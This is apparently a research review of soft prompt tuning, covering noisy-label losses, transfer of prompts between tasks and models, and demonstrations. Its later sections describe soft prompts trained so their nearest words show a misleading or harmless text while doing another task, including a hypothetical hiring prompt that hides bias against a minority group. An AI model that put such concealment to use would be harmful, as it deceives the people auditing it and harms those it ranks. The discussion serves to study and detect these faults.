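Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to an example's label. This loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the labels with the lowest probabilities have the most influence on training. This is useful when the labels are right, because the model has the most to learn from those examples, but wrong labels also tend to have low probabilities.

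Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a compromise:

L = (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, which is the mean absolute error up to a constant factor. The derivative of the loss with respect to p is −p^(q−1), compared with −1/p for cross-entropy, so each example's gradient is p^q times its cross-entropy gradient. Wu and colleagues used q = 0.7. At that setting, an example whose label the model gives probability p = 0.05 contributes about 12% of its cross-entropy gradient, and one at p = 0.9 contributes about 93%.

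Zhang and Sabuncu kept q below 1 because at q = 1 the loss becomes the mean absolute error, which trains networks slowly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a network trained with the mean absolute error reached at most 38.3% accuracy after 2,000 passes through the data, while one trained with cross-entropy exceeded that after seven. An untrained network gives every label a probability of about 0.01, and with the mean absolute error it learns very little from labels it considers so unlikely.

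Pan and colleagues found that the mean absolute error works well for soft prompts and trains them quickly, probably because CLIP already gives most correct labels a reasonable probability before training. Their method, NLPrompt, uses both this loss and cross-entropy. It first assigns each training image to a class by comparing CLIP's image and text vectors, with every class required to get an equal share of the images. It then trains the soft prompt with cross-entropy on images whose assigned class matches the given label, and with the mean absolute error on the rest.

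The table shows average accuracy across seven datasets, calculated from the paper's results. In the "next class" rows, all mislabeled examples of a class are given the label of the same other class.

| Wrong labels | Cross-entropy | Generalized cross-entropy | NLPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, random | 52.9 | 71.4 | 74.6 |
| 75%, random | 28.8 | 53.7 | 62.4 |
| 50%, next class | 38.5 | 61.3 | 68.3 |
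| 75%, next class | 14.7 | 32.4 | 47.8 |

Changing the loss accounts for most of the improvement, and the sorting step adds more as the labels get worse. But the sorting is far from exact. In a test on flowers with 10% of labels wrong, Pan and colleagues trained a soft prompt only on the examples that NLPrompt had set aside as suspect, and it reached 90.2% accuracy, so many of those labels must have been correct. The equal shares also suit these artificial datasets better than real ones, and Pan and colleagues leave unbalanced data to future work. On Food101N, a collection of food photographs with real labelling errors, NLPrompt scored 76.5% and ordinary prompt tuning 69.5%. In the earlier study, CLIP scored 77.3% on the related Food101 set without further training.

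Li and colleagues' method, Double-Softmax Prompt Tuning, has no sorting step and no constant to choose. Softmax is the function that turns a model's scores z into probabilities, and the method applies it twice:

L = −log softmax(softmax(z)) at the given label.

The first softmax produces numbers between 0 and 1, and the second treats them as scores. Because those scores can differ by at most 1, the loss can also vary by at most 1, whereas ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit. Whatever the number of classes, the loss is exactly 1 higher for a label with probability 0 under CLIP than for a label with probability 1.

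The next table compares how strongly one example pushes up the score of its given label under each loss. The values are calculated from the formulas for a two-class task.

| Probability of the given label | Cross-entropy | Generalized (q = 0.7) | Mean absolute error (1 − p) | Double softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
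| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Under cross-entropy, the labels to which CLIP assigns the lowest probability have the most influence on training. Under the other three losses, labels with intermediate probabilities have the most influence, and those with probabilities near zero have almost none.

Li and colleagues trained on whole datasets instead of 16 images per class, and used a stronger version of CLIP. With 80% of labels wrong at random, their method averaged 74.2% over nine datasets, compared with 68.8% for NLPrompt. With 90% wrong on Caltech101, a dataset of general objects, it scored 86.7%, slightly below NLPrompt's 87.8% but above the 81.4% CLIP scored without training. At that noise level, the right label was still about 11 times as common as any single wrong one.

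### When the labels are right and the prior is wrong

A method that discounts labels because they contradict the prior treats deliberate redefinitions the same way as annotators' mistakes. For example, a warehouse might decide that "damaged" now includes boxes with scuff marks. If CLIP gives "damaged" a probability of 0.05 for a scuffed box, generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.7 cuts that example's gradient to about an eighth of what it would be under standard cross-entropy, even though the warehouse wants the model to learn from it.

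No published experiment appears to test soft prompts on deliberately redefined labels. The closest is one of Li and colleagues' hardest tests, in which 80% of the images in each class were labeled with the name of a single other class. Most of the labels therefore followed a consistent new rule, as they would after a redefinition, but the researchers treated the new names as errors and scored every answer against the original names.

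On Caltech101, ordinary prompt tuning scored 10.5% and the double softmax 80.7%. An answer can't match both an image's original name and its new one, so the double softmax followed the new rule on at most 19.3% of the test images. Ordinary prompt tuning could have followed it on up to 89.5%, though some of its answers may have matched neither name. Scoring the same answers against the new names would show how often each method followed the rule.

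Training also contributed little to the high scores in this test. CLIP with no further training scored 81.4% on Caltech101. On a set of textures, it scored at least 42%, compared with 33.7% for the double softmax. Because most labels followed the wrong rule, a method could do no better than leave CLIP unchanged.

If a redefinition only swaps the names of the labels, a developer can avoid the problem by letting the model use the original names and renaming its answers afterwards. Cases like the scuffed boxes are harder because the redefinition changes which items belong to a class.

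A related drawback affects specialised subjects that CLIP knows little about. When Wu and colleagues trained on correct labels for aircraft models, the soft prompt scored 27.1%, while training the whole text encoder gave 35.3%. The text encoder was still ahead when a quarter of the labels were wrong, and fell behind only when half were. Discounting unlikely labels does not necessarily make this worse. With 40% of the aircraft labels wrong at random, Li and colleagues' method reached 36.5% and ordinary prompt tuning 34.7%, up from 24.4% without training. CLIP is probably unsure about aircraft more often than it is confidently wrong, and the double softmax discounts a label only when CLIP confidently disagrees with it.

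### Wrong labels in text

For language models, the closest evidence comes from Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*. They trained BERT, an older model that processes text but doesn't generate it, on two datasets. SST-5 grades film-review sentences on a five-point scale, and BANKING77 sorts bank customers' queries into 77 types. The table gives the best test accuracy at any point in training, then the average over the last few passes through the training data.

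| Data and wrong labels | Full fine-tuning: best, final | Trained prompts: best, final |
|---|---|---|
| SST-5, 60% random | 47.9, 35.5 | 47.7, 45.7 |
| BANKING77, 60% random | 78.2, 58.5 | 83.2, 77.2 |
| SST-5, 60% dependent on the text | 44.8, 38.9 | 42.8, 38.8 |

On SST-5 with random errors, prompt tuning and full fine-tuning had nearly the same best score, but full fine-tuning then lost 12 points as it memorised the wrong labels. A developer with a small set of reliably labelled examples could have stopped training before this drop. When the errors depended on the text, as human errors often do, prompt tuning had no advantage at this noise rate.

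These prompts act at every layer, as in prefix tuning, and a newly trained classifier produces the answer, so the labels are just numbered categories. The prompts resisted random label errors without any label words, so fixed class names can't be the only reason for robustness. LoRA and BitFit, which also train few values, did about as well. Kim and colleagues attribute the robustness to limited capacity, which makes wrong labels harder to memorise but also makes correct ones harder to learn. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument, proving that LoRA of a given rank can't fit every possible assignment of labels once the dataset is large enough.

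A tuning method that resists wrong labels may still handle corrupted inputs poorly. In *Exploring Robustness of Prefix Tuning in Noisy Data*, Balakrishnan, Fang and Zhu (2022) corrupted financial texts and found that performance fell more with prefix tuning than with full fine-tuning.

No study appears to have trained an ordinary soft prompt (at the input only, with fixed label words) on wrong labels for a text-only model. What the frozen model already learned about the words "positive" and "negative" might protect such a prompt from wrong labels, as CLIP's class names do. But T5 soft prompts often train on thousands of examples or more, and many text tasks have only two labels, so they can tolerate a far smaller share of wrong labels than a task with 100 classes.

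### Misleading instructions and label words

The instruction that accompanies each training example can also be misleading. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this with written prompts rather than soft ones, because they could control what written prompts mean. They wrote more than 30 templates for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some asked that question, some asked a different one, such as "Is this a sports news?", some contained an irrelevant remark about cooking stock, and others had no added text.

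The models included ALBERT (235 million weights), the adapted T5 from the prompt-tuning work, and T0, an instruction-tuned version of that T5. Webson and Pavlick trained these models' weights on 4 to 256 examples, and gave GPT-3 its examples in the prompt. Every model learned about as fast with irrelevant templates as with good ones. Many misleading templates did no harm either, but the results varied. T0 with 3 billion weights did as well with templates that asked about paraphrase, a related task, as with good ones, but did significantly worse with 8 to 128 examples when the template asked about something unrelated. According to the paper, each model did better with good instructions than with at least one of the two misleading kinds, but its table of significance tests shows no such difference for GPT-3 or the smallest T5.

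Without any examples, the most heavily instruction-tuned model, T0++, did score higher on average with good templates than with bad ones. Yet it scored 78% when the question in the template was whether the first sentence was grammatical, the same as with one of the good templates. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered this question correctly would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%.

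The label words mattered much more. With the same good template and 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant that the sentence followed and "no" meant that it didn't than when the two words were swapped. Arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog" also greatly slowed learning. Reasonable substitutes such as "agree" and "disagree" slowed it too, but less. T0 learned substantially faster from a misleading question with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a good question with "cat" and "dog".

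The reversed words are a small test of training on consistently wrong labels. Webson and Pavlick scored the models against the reversed meanings, so the 22-point deficit measures how far ALBERT was from adopting them after 32 examples, even though training could change every weight.

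## Reusing soft prompts on other tasks and models

A developer who has trained a soft prompt for film reviews can apply its vectors unchanged to other data, start new training from them, or move them to another model. Lester and colleagues tried only the first, and only between datasets for the same task. Each use needs separate evidence, because a soft prompt that fails when applied unchanged can still be a good starting point for new training.

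### Applying a soft prompt unchanged

Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, trained soft prompts for 17 tasks and applied each one to the other tasks without further training. The tasks covered sentiment, inference, ethical judgement, paraphrase, question answering and summarisation. They used the largest T5 model and RoBERTa-large, an older model with 330 million weights that fills in missing words.

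Soft prompts generally worked on other tasks of the same type. Some beat a soft prompt trained on the target task, especially if their own training set was larger. On tasks of a different type, most did no better than random vectors. The few exceptions included T5 prompts for question answering and summarisation, which worked to some extent on sentiment tasks.

The failures to transfer between task types have two possible explanations. The soft prompt may contain nothing useful for the new task, or it may contain something useful but lead the model to answer with the wrong labels. Lester and colleagues inferred that soft prompts store the allowed labels, and a model that answers an inference question with "positive" is marked wrong even if it processed the question correctly. Further training can correct the labels, so if the second explanation is right, a soft prompt that fails on a new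 task should still be a useful starting point for training on it.

### Starting new training from an old soft prompt

Vu, Lester and colleagues (2021), in *SPoT*, trained a soft prompt on one or more source tasks, then used it as the starting values of the prompt for a new task. Their best source was GLUE, a collection of eight English tasks, and their main test was SuperGLUE, which shares one task with GLUE. The table gives average SuperGLUE scores for a T5 with 220 million weights.

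| Starting values | 30,000 training steps | 262,144 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors of common words | 63.1 | 66.6 |
| Soft prompt trained on GLUE | 70.7 | 73.2 |

The paper reports a gain of 10.1 points, the difference between the lowest and highest scores in the table. Longer training alone accounts for 3.5 of those points. With equal training, starting from the GLUE prompt adds 6.6 or 7.6 points, which is still a large gain for a model this small.

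The largest T5 gained 2.4 points and averaged 91.2. A reused soft prompt also benefits from the labelled data of its source tasks, so the fairest comparison is with a model whose weights were trained on the same data. When Vu and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on GLUE and then on each task, it averaged 90.1.

How well a soft prompt transferred depended on the tasks it was first trained on. For the small T5, a prompt trained only on the inference dataset MNLI averaged 72.6, almost as good as one trained on all of GLUE. A prompt trained on a mix of 56 datasets averaged only 67.9, and one trained on a group of common-sense tasks averaged 64.0, which is worse than starting the prompt from ordinary words.

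Vu and colleagues also tested 160 pairs of source and target tasks. Starting from a soft prompt trained on MNLI raised the score on CB, an inference task with only 250 training examples, from 92.7 to 97.0. Some pairs were useful even though the tasks had little in common. For example, starting from a soft prompt for a reading-comprehension task cut errors by 20% on a task of identifying what a pronoun refers to. This supports the idea that a soft prompt can be a useful starting point for another type of task, even if it would fail there without more training.

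The results from Su and colleagues are similar but less consistent. For each task, they started training from the soft prompt that had worked best on it without further training. On T5, 13 of 17 tasks improved and four got worse. On RoBERTa, seven of 13 improved, three got worse and three stayed the same. They mainly wanted to save time, because prompt tuning usually takes much longer than full fine-tuning. Training on T5 was about twice as fast for the median task and almost 50 times as fast for two tasks, but training on RoBERTa was only a little faster and sometimes slower.

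### Bad starting points and measures of similarity

Starting from a trained soft prompt can also give worse results than starting from a fresh one, which researchers call negative transfer. In *Mitigate Negative Transfer with Similarity Heuristic Lifelong Prompt Tuning* (Wu, Jiang and Lian, 2024), ordinary prompt tuning reached 78.67% accuracy on the inference task RTE, but starting from a soft prompt that sorts Yahoo questions by topic lowered this to 73.33%. Transfer between two sentiment tasks helped, however. Starting from a soft prompt for Amazon reviews raised accuracy on Yelp reviews by 2.4 points.

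A second test in the same paper is less convincing. It used 16 training examples per class and moved soft prompts among four datasets. Starting from a trained prompt lowered the average score in seven of twelve pairs, but every difference was smaller than the spread between runs for at least one of the two scores. Negative transfer is a risk, but this experiment is too small to show how common it is.

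A developer with a library of soft prompts would like to know in advance which will help. Vu and colleagues compared the soft prompts themselves. They trained one briefly on each task, averaged its vectors, and took the cosine similarity of the averages:

similarity = cos(mean of p₁ … p_L, mean of q₁ … q_L).

Tasks of the same type usually scored as similar. The measure seems to depend more on the type of task than on the subject of the texts, since an inference dataset made from SQuAD's questions was not close to SQuAD. But the correlation between similarity and the benefit of transfer was statistically significant for only four of ten target tasks. An MNLI soft prompt reduced errors on BoolQ by 19%, even though the similarity between the two tasks was only 0.4.

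Using the most similar of 48 source prompts raised the average score over the ten tasks from 74.7 to 76.2. Trying the 15 most similar and keeping the best result raised it to 80.1, close to the 80.7 from trying all 48. Some of this improvement comes from making more attempts, because the best of 15 will beat a single attempt even if the 15 are chosen at random. The paper doesn't compare its selections with random ones, so how much the similarity measure contributes is unclear.

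Su and colleagues instead compared what two soft prompts do inside the model. They ran each one without any input text and recorded which neurons in the top feed-forward layers were active. If one soft prompt activates the set of neurons A and the other activates B, their overlap is

|A ∩ B| / √(|A| |B|).

This measure had a rank correlation of 0.50 with how well prompts transferred unchanged in RoBERTa, and 0.37 in the largest T5. The best measure based on the vectors alone reached 0.45 and 0.34, so using the model's internals helped only a little. Both kinds of measure worked less well in larger versions of T5.

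Wu and colleagues let training decide. A small network turns each input of the new task into a vector x, and each earlier soft prompt, condensed into a single vector pᵢ, gets the weight

αᵢ = exp(x · pᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(x · pⱼ / τ),

where τ controls how unequal the weights are. The network trains together with the new soft prompt, so earlier soft prompts that improve the answers gain weight. Those above a threshold become part of the new soft prompt. For the rest, the method trains the new soft prompt to make the model behave differently from the way it behaves with them. These weights measure usefulness more directly than resemblance does, but a developer only learns them by training on the new task.

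### Moving a soft prompt to another model

A soft prompt trained for one model usually doesn't work in another, because each model learns its own representation of words. Su and colleagues therefore trained a projector, a two-layer network that converts a RoBERTa soft prompt into one for T5. They first trained it to imitate a T5 soft prompt for the same task, which worked on that task but did no better than random vectors on others. They then trained it on either MNLI or a set of laptop reviews to produce prompts that make T5 answer correctly. The table shows T5's accuracy on tasks the projector was not trained on.

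| Soft prompt given to T5 | QNLI (inference) | SNLI (inference) | IMDB (sentiment) | SST-2 (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on T5 for the task | 95.2 | 93.4 | 96.5 | 97.4 |
| From RoBERTa, projector trained on MNLI | 82.7 | 88.2 | 49.7 | 48.8 |
| From RoBERTa, projector trained on laptop reviews | 50.7 | 33.6 | 82.9 | 89.3 |
| Random vectors | 49.3 | 31.9 | 49.7 | 49.0 |

The projector worked only for tasks of the type it had trained on, which leaves some doubt about how much information came from RoBERTa. A projector trained on one task could learn to produce roughly the same T5 soft prompt for any input. If that task were MNLI, the prompt would do well on SNLI and badly on sentiment, as in the table, because T5 soft prompts transfer between tasks of the same type. Ruling this out would require comparing the projected SNLI prompt with T5's own MNLI prompt on SNLI, but the paper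 compares it only with a prompt trained for SNLI and with random vectors.

Models from the same developer may be similar enough to share soft prompts without a projector. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the September 2026 study of object detection, loaded soft prompts for Qwen3-VL-8B directly into a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. For comparison, it converted each soft prompt into written instructions and gave those to the newer model. The soft prompts did better than the instructions on 18 of 20 datasets, with an average detection score of 11.6 against 9.3.

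However, the newer model averaged 9.9 with neither the vectors nor the written instructions. The instructions therefore made it slightly worse, so beating them is weak evidence that the vectors help. Compared with the newer model without them, the vectors helped on 13 datasets, by 2.9 points on average, and hurt on seven, by 3.1. Their overall average in that comparison was 10.7, not 11.6, and the study's main text doesn't explain the difference. The same soft prompts had averaged 14.7 on the original model. Even these figures may be somewhat high, because the researchers had chosen where to insert the vectors by looking at the test data. A developer who upgrades a model should expect to retrain its soft prompts, or at least to test whether the new model does better with each one than without it.

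### Soft prompts with demonstrations

A developer can also place demonstrations after a soft prompt. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How Does In-Context Learning Help Prompt Tuning?* on five text-generation tasks, using three models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. For each input, they used the most similar training example as the only demonstration.

Adding a demonstration during training and testing gave a higher score than the soft prompt alone in only seven of 15 comparisons. It helped when the demonstration closely resembled the new input and could lower the score when it didn't. The largest consistent gain was on ToTTo, where the model describes part of a table in a sentence. More than 85% of its test items had a very similar training example. In one case, the demonstration gave a South Carolina governor's number and years in office, and the correct answer was almost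 the same sentence with another governor's details.

Sun and colleagues also added demonstrations to soft prompts trained without demonstrations, and removed them from soft prompts trained with them. The table gives the results for BLOOM, the smallest of the three models. The five tasks are scored differently, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Demonstration only | Soft prompt only | Demonstration added after training | Demonstration in training and test | Demonstration removed after training |
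|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo (table to sentence) | 35.1 | 36.0 | 38.9 | 47.1 | 16.7 |
| DART (data to sentence) | 23.9 | 40.6 | 35.9 | 41.3 | 4.4 |
| Spider (question to database query) | 3.9 | 35.6 | 18.3 | 33.6 | 24.9 |
| MTOP (request to formal command) | 18.5 | 12.9 | 31.9 | 60.5 | 0.0 |
| Logic2Text (logic to sentence) | 70.1 | 85.8 | 79.1 | 85.8 | 72.9 |

How a soft prompt was trained seems to determine whether it makes a model depend more on demonstrations. Soft prompts trained with a demonstration depended on having one, most obviously on MTOP, where removing it cut the score from 60.5 to zero. Adding a demonstration to soft prompts trained without one raised the score on two tasks and lowered it on three.

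This doesn't show how the model uses labels, or the written answers that take their place in these tasks, because removing a demonstration removes its input, answer and layout together. Sun and colleagues report no test with random or flipped labels, and their tasks have no fixed labels to flip. They could have kept the demonstrations and swapped their answers, as Malu and colleagues later did with translations. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the combination would follow a redefinition or repeat a mistake.

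Demonstrations also made soft prompts more useful on other tasks. A soft prompt for DART did poorly on ToTTo by itself, but it scored 41.7 with a ToTTo demonstration, compared with 35.1 for the demonstration alone. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that the soft prompt helps the model use the demonstration better. The soft prompt may instead give the model a general tendency to turn data into sentences, which both tasks require.

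The paper also says that adding demonstrations makes training more stable. This was true of BLOOM on MTOP, where results varied by 16.4 points between runs with the soft prompt alone and by 0.7 with a demonstration. But with GPT-2 XL on the same task, the variation rose from 5.6 to 14.9 points.

*Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) uses the demonstrations as the soft prompt's starting values and then trains the vectors. This makes the labels in the demonstrations trainable too, so training can correct a wrong label if most of the training data contradicts it. Consistently wrong data would instead push correct labels toward wrong ones.

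### Soft prompts whose nearest words mislead

A developer who wants to read somebody else's soft prompt before reusing it can replace each vector with the nearest word in the model's vocabulary. Lester and colleagues did this with T5 and found label words near the prompt's vectors. However, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that the resulting text can be almost anything, including a description of a different task.

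They first chose a text, such as the instructions for an unrelated task, and looked up its word vectors E. They then trained a soft prompt P of the same length L to minimise

loss(P) + γ · |P − E|² / L.

The first term rewards correct answers on the task, and the second penalises distance from the chosen text. The constant γ sets the balance between them, and a value of 0.01 worked well. Training started from E. For comparison, the researchers also trained soft prompts from the same starting point without the penalty.

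The experiments used GPT-2 Large and 62 texts, including 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. The last column of the table shows how closely the nearest words matched the chosen text, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Dataset | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Match with chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, two classes) | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five classes) | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
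| AGNews (news topics) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| TREC (types of question) | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

Matching soft prompts to the misleading text lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 2 points. One soft prompt classified film reviews as well as the average unpenalised one, although its nearest words formed a line of code that keeps a number within a range. On SST-2, the relative loss in accuracy fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Very short soft prompts were harder to match to the misleading text, and with only four vectors the match score fell below 60.

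This is possible because many different vectors share the same nearest word. Training can move a vector without changing that word, and the model's many layers can turn the small movement into a large difference in behaviour.

Khashabi and colleagues produced these soft prompts deliberately, so the results don't show how often ordinary soft prompts are misleading. They also tried accurate descriptions of each task as the chosen text, but soft prompts near these descriptions had no advantage. Their average relative loss was 1.6%, compared with 1.5% for irrelevant texts.

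The nearest words sometimes revealed the task. In one sentence chosen for SST-5, the nearest word to one vector changed from "passive" to "terrible", and accuracy rose from 51.2% to 53.6%. An attentive reader might notice a word like that, but a perfect match with the chosen sentence reduced accuracy so little that someone who wanted to hide the task could easily remove it.

Recent attempts to make soft prompts readable have not solved this problem. One of Huang and colleagues' geometric measures had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy, but both change during training, so they could rise together even if the measure contained no information about the task.

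In the object-detection study, the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B to describe its trained vectors directly, but it tended to describe the blank space that the vectors had started from. It did better when they showed it training images and asked it to describe the objects being detected. They then condensed these descriptions into written instructions, which they gave to the model without the soft prompt.

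The instructions averaged 12.5 on the detection score, compared with 12.2 for instructions produced by the same procedure with no soft prompt at any stage. The soft prompt improved the instructions on ten datasets and made them worse on the other ten. Most of the text therefore reflected the model's existing knowledge of the images, which may be why it transferred so poorly to the newer model.

*Your Model Already Knows* also reports that replacing each trained vector with its nearest word or image patch kept most of the improvement. This is a better check than reading the words, because it tests whether they account for the behaviour. The result is puzzling because the nearest words stayed close to the blank space, which the researchers had chosen for having no effect on the prompt's meaning. The most encouraging finding is that, in a small arithmetic test, the model could often describe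 a soft prompt exactly if the question resembled those in its training. However, the model still generates that description under the soft prompt's influence, and someone could train a soft prompt to also produce a harmless description.

### Checking an adapted model

Khashabi and colleagues give the example of a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications. The words nearest to the prompt describe a fair assessment of qualifications, but the prompt lowers the ranking of applicants from a minority group. A customer who reads those words and tries a few applications could miss the bias.

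Labels present the same difficulty. If a soft prompt for film reviews has "positive" and "negative" among its nearest words, that suggests which answers it allows, but not which reviews get which answer. A soft prompt trained on flipped labels could have the same nearest words as one trained on correct labels.

A few clear-cut reviews would expose a complete reversal, but rarer faults require many more tests. If a soft prompt gives a wrong answer on a fraction f of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is

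(1 − f)ⁿ.

A fault that affects one input in 100 has a 37% chance of being missed in 100 tests and a 5% chance in 300. Finding such faults is somewhat easier because the model is frozen, so a developer can run the same unlabelled inputs with and without the soft prompt and examine the cases where the answers differ. This works only if the model can already do the task reasonably well without the prompt.
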